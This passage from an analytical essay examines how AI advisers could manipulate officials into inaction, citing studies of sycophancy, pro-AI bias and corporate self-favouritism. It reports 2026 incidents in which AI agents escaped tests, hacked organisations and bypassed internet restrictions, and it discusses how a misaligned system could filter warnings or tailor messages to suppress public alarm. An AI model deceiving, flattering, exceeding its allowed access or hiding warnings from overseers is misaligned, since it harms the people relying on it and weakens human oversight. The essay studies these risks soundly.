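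Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for society and culture and less than 1% for software development.

The AI rarely invented facts. Much more often, it enthusiastically agreed with something the user already believed, and the user then built on that. Users also gave a thumbs-up to the conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, so training a model on such ratings could make the problem worse.

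In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some of them then sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions, so agreement from an AI can move people to act as well as keep them passive. A flattering adviser supports whatever its user already wants to do. If the minister hopes to hear that the handover is going well, flattery favours inaction, but if the minister already suspects the system, the adviser might encourage action by praising those suspicions.

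Sharma and colleagues could look at only one conversation at a time and see only what users typed, so they would have missed a user whose judgement shifted slowly over two years of ordinary briefings. They think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who got flattering AI advice about a conflict with someone else were less willing to take steps to repair it than people who got advice without the flattery. The difference was 28% when the chat was hypothetical and 10% when participants chatted with the AI live. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

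This comes closer than the petition experiments to showing an AI that keeps people from acting. But the experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, so part of the difference may have arisen because the less flattering AI encouraged people to make up. They also measured willingness to act, not what people went on to do. The mechanism is probably similar to that of the engineer's memo summary. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so users may have lacked something they needed to see that they should act.

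These effects may be modest on average. Barnes guessed that persuasion, considered separately from the alignment problem, was about a tenth as large a threat as that problem. But even a small loss of judgement could be serious if it came just when a society needed to notice a new danger.

### What chatbots say about AI and its makers

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots play down the dangers of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five suggestions on what to study, what to invest in, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it should appear, so they also asked the models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title, to an AI-related one, raised the estimate by about 10%. In the official records, the AI jobs paid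 only about 2.7% more than the jobs they were paired with.

A chatbot may therefore suggest AI first when a minister asks how to run the grid more cheaply. But models that favour AI can still rate it as dangerous. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

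The researchers' and models' answers differed most in their spread. The middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%, while the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. An official who gets answers near 10% from five chatbots may think that five independent advisers agree, when the chatbots were mostly trained on the same text. The typical model's estimate also rose with price, from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, so a ministry that chose a cheaper chatbot might get a lower estimate.

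But the minister's question is about one system, and its maker has a stake in the answer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories, each of which reflected badly on one of those companies. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was. The table shows how much more favourable a company's models were when the story was about their own maker, after allowing for differences between models and between stories. A score of 1 would mean the models were as favourable as possible to their own maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

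| Company | Partiality to itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect is clear for the first four companies and absent, or too small to detect, for the other three. For each of the first four, Finke and Casper also print the most favourable answer that the company's newest model gave about it. All four answers advise against doing much. For example, xAI's model recommended no changes, and DeepSeek's wrote that there was no reason for more regulation. These are extreme cases, in reply to prompts that demanded a single position, and some of the advice is sensible. Anthropic's model was discussing a fairly minor complaint,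 from a customer who had waited more than a month for help with a bill.

Two of Anthropic's models sometimes treated a conversation as a possible test by the user, particularly when a story described events after their training. In one answer, the model described the message as a possible attempt to see whether it would accept fabricated documents about Anthropic. Real warnings about an AI system often concern events after its training too, so a system could dismiss the engineer's memo as a probable fake even if it were not trying to protect itself.

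Finke and Casper can't tell why the four companies' models behave this way. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by using text written by loyal employees. Or a model might have developed the aim by itself, because its maker's reputation is useful to it. Each company's newest model was its least partial, which could be due to real progress, better recognition of tests, or chance.

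The ministry could still use their method by giving the system memos that warn about the handover and others that warn just as seriously about flood defences. If its summaries soften both sets of warnings, it has probably learned that ministers dislike bad news, and its developer should change the training. If they soften only the warnings about the handover, something is biasing the system in the handover's favour, and another supplier's system should summarise those memos while someone investigates the cause.

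### Giving up control without persuasion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI without anyone changing their mind about anything. Governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears. Anyone who refuses to hand work to AI falls behind competitors who use it.

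In the grid story, suppose a neighbouring country's AI cuts electricity bills by a tenth, and voters ask why theirs have not fallen. The minister has read the engineer's memo in full and believes it, but gives AI control of one more region because refusing would lose votes this year and the danger might never arrive. The next minister does the same. After ten years, politicians still sign the laws, but they depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

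This minister is not fatalistic, because the minister thinks refusing would work. But a country that refused alone would fall behind the other. Better information would not help much with that, but an agreement between the two countries to keep some regions under human control might.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the distinction between inducing inaction and inducing action matters less than it seems, because a misaligned AI could get what it needs by being useful and waiting. They argue from incentives and don't measure how fast AI is gaining influence, though they suggest ways to do so, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions AI makes. Without such measurements, it is hard to know whether AI is gaining influence fast enough to make manipulation unnecessary.

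### Rival systems, distrust and honest alarms

A rival's AI might protect the minister by exposing the system's falsehoods, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the rival AI would need both the motive and the opportunity to do so. Systems with different goals might still find it useful to cooperate, and a rival AI that never sees the original memo can't detect that the summary is misleading. Even if the two systems argued in front of the minister, the minister might pick a favourite, stop trusting both, or attribute the dispute to the sort of mistake that AI makes.

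This reply is reasonable, but the evidence on current systems supports it better for some falsehoods than for others. Models from the first four companies in the table treat their own maker more leniently than its competitors, so it makes sense to ask one company's chatbot about another's product. Asking a rival helps much less when all the systems share a bias. For example, all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries.

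The second objection is that many people distrust AI. The essay predicts that these people will lose out to those who trust it, because checking everything is slow. That may be true of companies in a fast market, but a minister who reads the original memos is unlikely to lose the job over it soon. A better reply is that people can distrust AI in general and still rely on it. In one example from the essay, a Canadian politician who campaigned against AI taking workers' jobs reportedly used ChatGPT, perhaps through his staff, to answer questions from the public. Distrust can also keep people passive, as the earlier discussion of helplessness suggested.

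A commenter under the essay objects that politicians already have biased human advisers, such as experts who exaggerate threats from their own field, and democracies have survived them. The author answers that a human adviser could rarely influence everyone else in the building, and that the politician still did most of the thinking. The commenter agrees that people would be tempted to defer to a much more capable AI on every question of strategy, but thinks calling this "persuasion" is wrong.

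Another commenter describes a recent British case in which the police banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because of evidence an AI had made up, such as an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The police accepted the claim though nobody had set out to persuade them. But outsiders discovered the error, and the local police chief resigned. Anyone can look up whether a match took place, while only the engineer and the system have access to what the summary of the memo left out.

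The same trusted adviser could also raise an alarm. An honest system might put the memo at the top of the minister's list and explain why eleven unapproved commands are serious. The minister would give this warning more weight than one from an engineer they had never met. The answers Kauk collected suggest that current models will at least name loss of control as a danger when asked.

But a misaligned adviser could also use this trust, telling the minister that the grid will fail this winter unless the handover finishes early and asking for a signature. Trust therefore makes it easier to induce action as well as inaction. The politician in the essay, for example, is being talked into distrusting and perhaps dismissing an adviser. Filtering gives inaction an additional advantage, because leaving something out of a summary can stop the minister from acting on it but can't by itself get the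 minister to sign anything.

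## How people and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. An AI can't easily hide a break-in once the victim has noticed it, but an AI adviser can leave a warning out of a summary.

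This and two other incidents in 2026 test the view that a visible accident revives alarm. They seem to have affected AI companies a lot and governments less. Americans' answers to the few questions that pollsters asked both before and after July changed surprisingly little.

### When people found out

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

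On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that these tests dated back to April. The third incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
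|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | June | September |

The Medicare case could not have alarmed the Australian public in June, July or August, because people did not yet know about it. An event can revive alarm only once people learn of it, so the disclosure date is the one that matters to a manipulator.

In the worked model, an alarming event has a 5% chance of happening each month, so the chance that calm lasts six months is about 74%. If people learn of each event three months late, only events in the first three months can disturb them within the six months, and the chance of calm rises to about 86%. Over 24 months, the same delay raises the chance only from about 29% to 34%. A three-month delay would therefore help the grid system a lot if the handover took six months, but not much if it took two years.

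A delay can also backfire. In June, few people had heard of AI agents breaking into anything. By September, the Medicare case fitted a pattern that newspapers had been describing for weeks, and people could ask why they had not heard about it sooner.

### AI companies stopped some of their own work

OpenAI said in August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

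On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

These pauses are the best evidence that the incidents changed what people did. The companies paused after specific failures, even though they lost time against their rivals by doing so. But the first pauses were short, and the new failure came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. An overseer who is alarmed enough to stop may still restart before solving the problem.

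The wider calls for a slowdown are harder to attribute to the incidents. They included a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed it was time to pace development.

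Amodei also wrote in his essay that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He might have written the essay for that reason alone, even if no agent had broken into anything. Companies that have had to pause also have a commercial reason to want their rivals to slow down.

These people were also worried before July. The Straits Times mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September because they feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and another, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. People don't usually arrive at such views in a few weeks. The incidents may have mobilised people who were already worried, much as most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments came from people who already supported the cause.

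### Governments investigated and signed an accord

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, investigated OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after the summer's events, but Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The incident therefore can't be why the FTC started investigating, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

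Some binding state rules in force by the end of 2026 also predated that year's incidents, so they were not a result of them. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In Australia, the Medicare case led to questions at a hearing, which is a more direct response but far short of a new law.

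President Trump resisted the calls for restraint, saying in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Blaze reports that he also rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban artificial superintelligence, because he wanted America to lead the AI race. This is the danger mentioned earlier, that a display of AI's power can persuade a government to hurry.

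Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and the accord a "constitution" with which the companies would police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC News's report on an October poll.

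The incidents and the warnings that followed probably helped bring about the accord, since the president had shown little interest in guardrails before. But it was a much weaker response than Germany's after Fukushima. In October, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, American lawmakers were still considering what to do, if anything. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, according to The Straits Times, so the lack of a federal law by October is weak evidence that Congress would never pass one.

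### Polls that asked the same question twice

To find out whether the incidents alarmed the public, we need polls that asked the same question before and after July. Only a few exist, and the table shows the most useful ones, all from the United States.

| Pollster and view | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September |
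| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | Below 39% in every poll since March | 36% in August, 39% in September |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September |
| YouGov: the same (conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September |

The first row is the best evidence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,397 adults, reached by calling random telephone numbers between 19 and 23 March. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen by 11 points in under a year. A second Quinnipiac survey with the same title, released on 30 September, found that share "little changed", at 53%, so most of the increase came before the break-in.

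The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true figure could have risen by almost 3 points or fallen by almost 7, so these polls can't rule out a small increase in concern. The question is also about people's own daily lives, which the incidents hardly affected, so someone could find the break-in frightening and still expect AI to help with their shopping.

The Reuters/Ipsos question is about society, so it should measure this kind of worry better. The September poll of 1,277 adults ended on the 20th and found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact, the highest figure since the question began in March. But the margin of error was 3 points, so a difference of up to about 4 points between two polls of that size could be due to chance. The increase also came after August, when the July incidents were already public. If the increase was real, AI researchers'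 warnings in September are at least as likely to have caused it as the incidents were. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers the danger that the incidents seem most relevant to. Between 2023 and September 2026, liberals' concern rose by 19 points, while conservatives' hardly changed. These figures don't show how much of the rise came after July, and the fear was already increasing in 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The gap between the groups suggests that people's politics affect how they interpret the danger, as in the nuclear cases. A shared shock would presumably have raised conservatives' concern too, unless something reassured them, such as the president calling the warnings a hoax.

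Pew Research Center (2026) has asked a similar question for longer. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. The one large increase followed the release of a popular product, ChatGPT, rather than an accident. Pew's next survey will be a good test of whether the incidents produced another large increase.

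The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania could provide an even better test by repeating its survey questions. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), and its next round ran from 16 June to 19 July, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). That round ended the day before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in, so another round would show what changed afterwards.

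### Polls that only seem comparable

Two polls taken three weeks apart differed by 18 points on whether AI was bad for society, probably mostly because of differences in how the question was asked, rather than because Americans had become more alarmed. In September, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society. Three weeks later, in an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society. Half of those in the first poll said they were not sure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the second chose either good or bad.

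Polls can just as easily be read as showing that people calmed down over the summer. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the figure was 64% in a later poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. But the two pollsters recruit people differently and may have offered different answer options, so the lower figure may not reflect a change in opinion.

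Roser shows how much a poll's results can depend on how its respondents were recruited. In one poll on a panel that anyone could join, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Roser therefore used only surveys based on random samples, and all five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. Only one of the five, the October Ipsos poll, took place entirely after the break-in.

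Support for a slowdown was high after the incidents, but it also depended on the question:

- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue.
- Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

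Between about half and more than three quarters of respondents, depending on the poll, wanted AI companies to slow down, pause or stop. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these figures don't show that the incidents increased support for this.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves, even after a summer in which the agents had been the main story. An incident can be widely reported without changing why people think a technology is dangerous.

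### Worried people with other priorities

Even before July, many voters who thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct had other priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

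These figures imply that only about one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general. "Don't care" may be unfair to the rest. Some may have thought that nothing could be done or that extinction was a long way off, and others may have said "likely" without much thought. The survey doesn't distinguish fatalism from indifference. Either way, a manipulator would not need to convince these voters that AI was safe, because most of them already treated something else as more urgent.

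In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an Ipsos poll in October, 33% said there was a high risk of extinction. Repeating Jain's question about priorities would be more useful for finding out whether alarm leads to action than asking again how worried people are.

The campaign for the November midterm elections is some evidence that AI had become a bigger political issue. The Czech news report *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (iDNES.cz) says that, less than two weeks before the vote, AI and data centres were important issues in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration's approach, especially its support for data centres.

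Those candidates may have been responding more to concern about electricity bills than to rogue agents. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 65% of Americans already opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The survey offered only these three reasons, so it would not have picked up a fear of losing control of AI. Worried neighbours can oppose a data centre because it has a specific location and needs permission to build, whereas people alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in had no such obvious target.

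This also makes the election results hard to interpret. A candidate who criticised AI and won might have done so because voters feared job losses, disliked a local building project or cared about something unrelated to technology. To find an effect of the incidents, a pollster would have to ask voters why they chose a candidate, and ideally would have asked similar voters before July.

### Did the voluntary steps take the pressure off?

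The White House accord was a joint promise, the kind that most weakened demand for environmental laws. But in the Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, about two weeks after the signing, most Democrats and most Republicans said that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. iDNES.cz also reports that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

The accord could still have had a smaller effect. In March, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough, but that was a different pollster, six months before the accord, so these figures would not reveal a ten-point drop in support for regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but AP-NORC conducted that survey in September, before people could have heard much about the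 accord.

One reason to expect only a small effect is that most Americans don't trust the people who made the promises. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. An inspection scheme would not much reassure the grid engineers if they thought the supplier was dishonest.

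Officials may respond differently. A president who opposes regulation can point to the accord as proof that something is being done, and legislators can say they should wait to see whether it works. The accord could then delay a law even if it reassured hardly any voters. This effect would be hard to detect in a public poll, and it would matter more than the effect on voters because legislators pass the laws.

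The polls also stop too early to show whether concern had faded by December. The latest survey in Roser's mid-November collection was from October, three months after the break-in and one month after the warnings from AI researchers. Approval of nuclear power took years to recover after some accidents, so even a December poll would have been an early measure of whether concern would last.

### Nobody is known to have been keeping people calm

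The largest problem with using 2026 as a test is that the public was already worried. In March, more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. The view being tested is that alarm returns after someone has suppressed it, but nobody is known to have been using a highly capable AI to suppress it. The industry's political campaigns were ordinary lobbying, and most of the public remained unconvinced.

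The incidents also became public through detection and disclosure that a manipulator would try to prevent. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. Outside investigators then published accounts of the incidents. In the grid story, the system keeps its own logs and writes the minister's summaries, so it might have described the same break-in to the minister as an unexplained fault at another company.

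After the news broke, a manipulator could also have told conservatives that the warnings were a hoax, liberals that the companies would never accept limits, and everyone else that the agents had only been trying to pass a test. Many Americans heard messages like these in 2026 anyway, from people who may well have believed them. Nobody knows how much better a capable AI would have been at matching each message to the person most likely to accept it.

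The harm was also limited. The break-ins affected computer systems, and most people went about their day. A two-day blackout would give far more people a reason to act, so the small changes in the polls are weak evidence of how the public would respond to a blackout.
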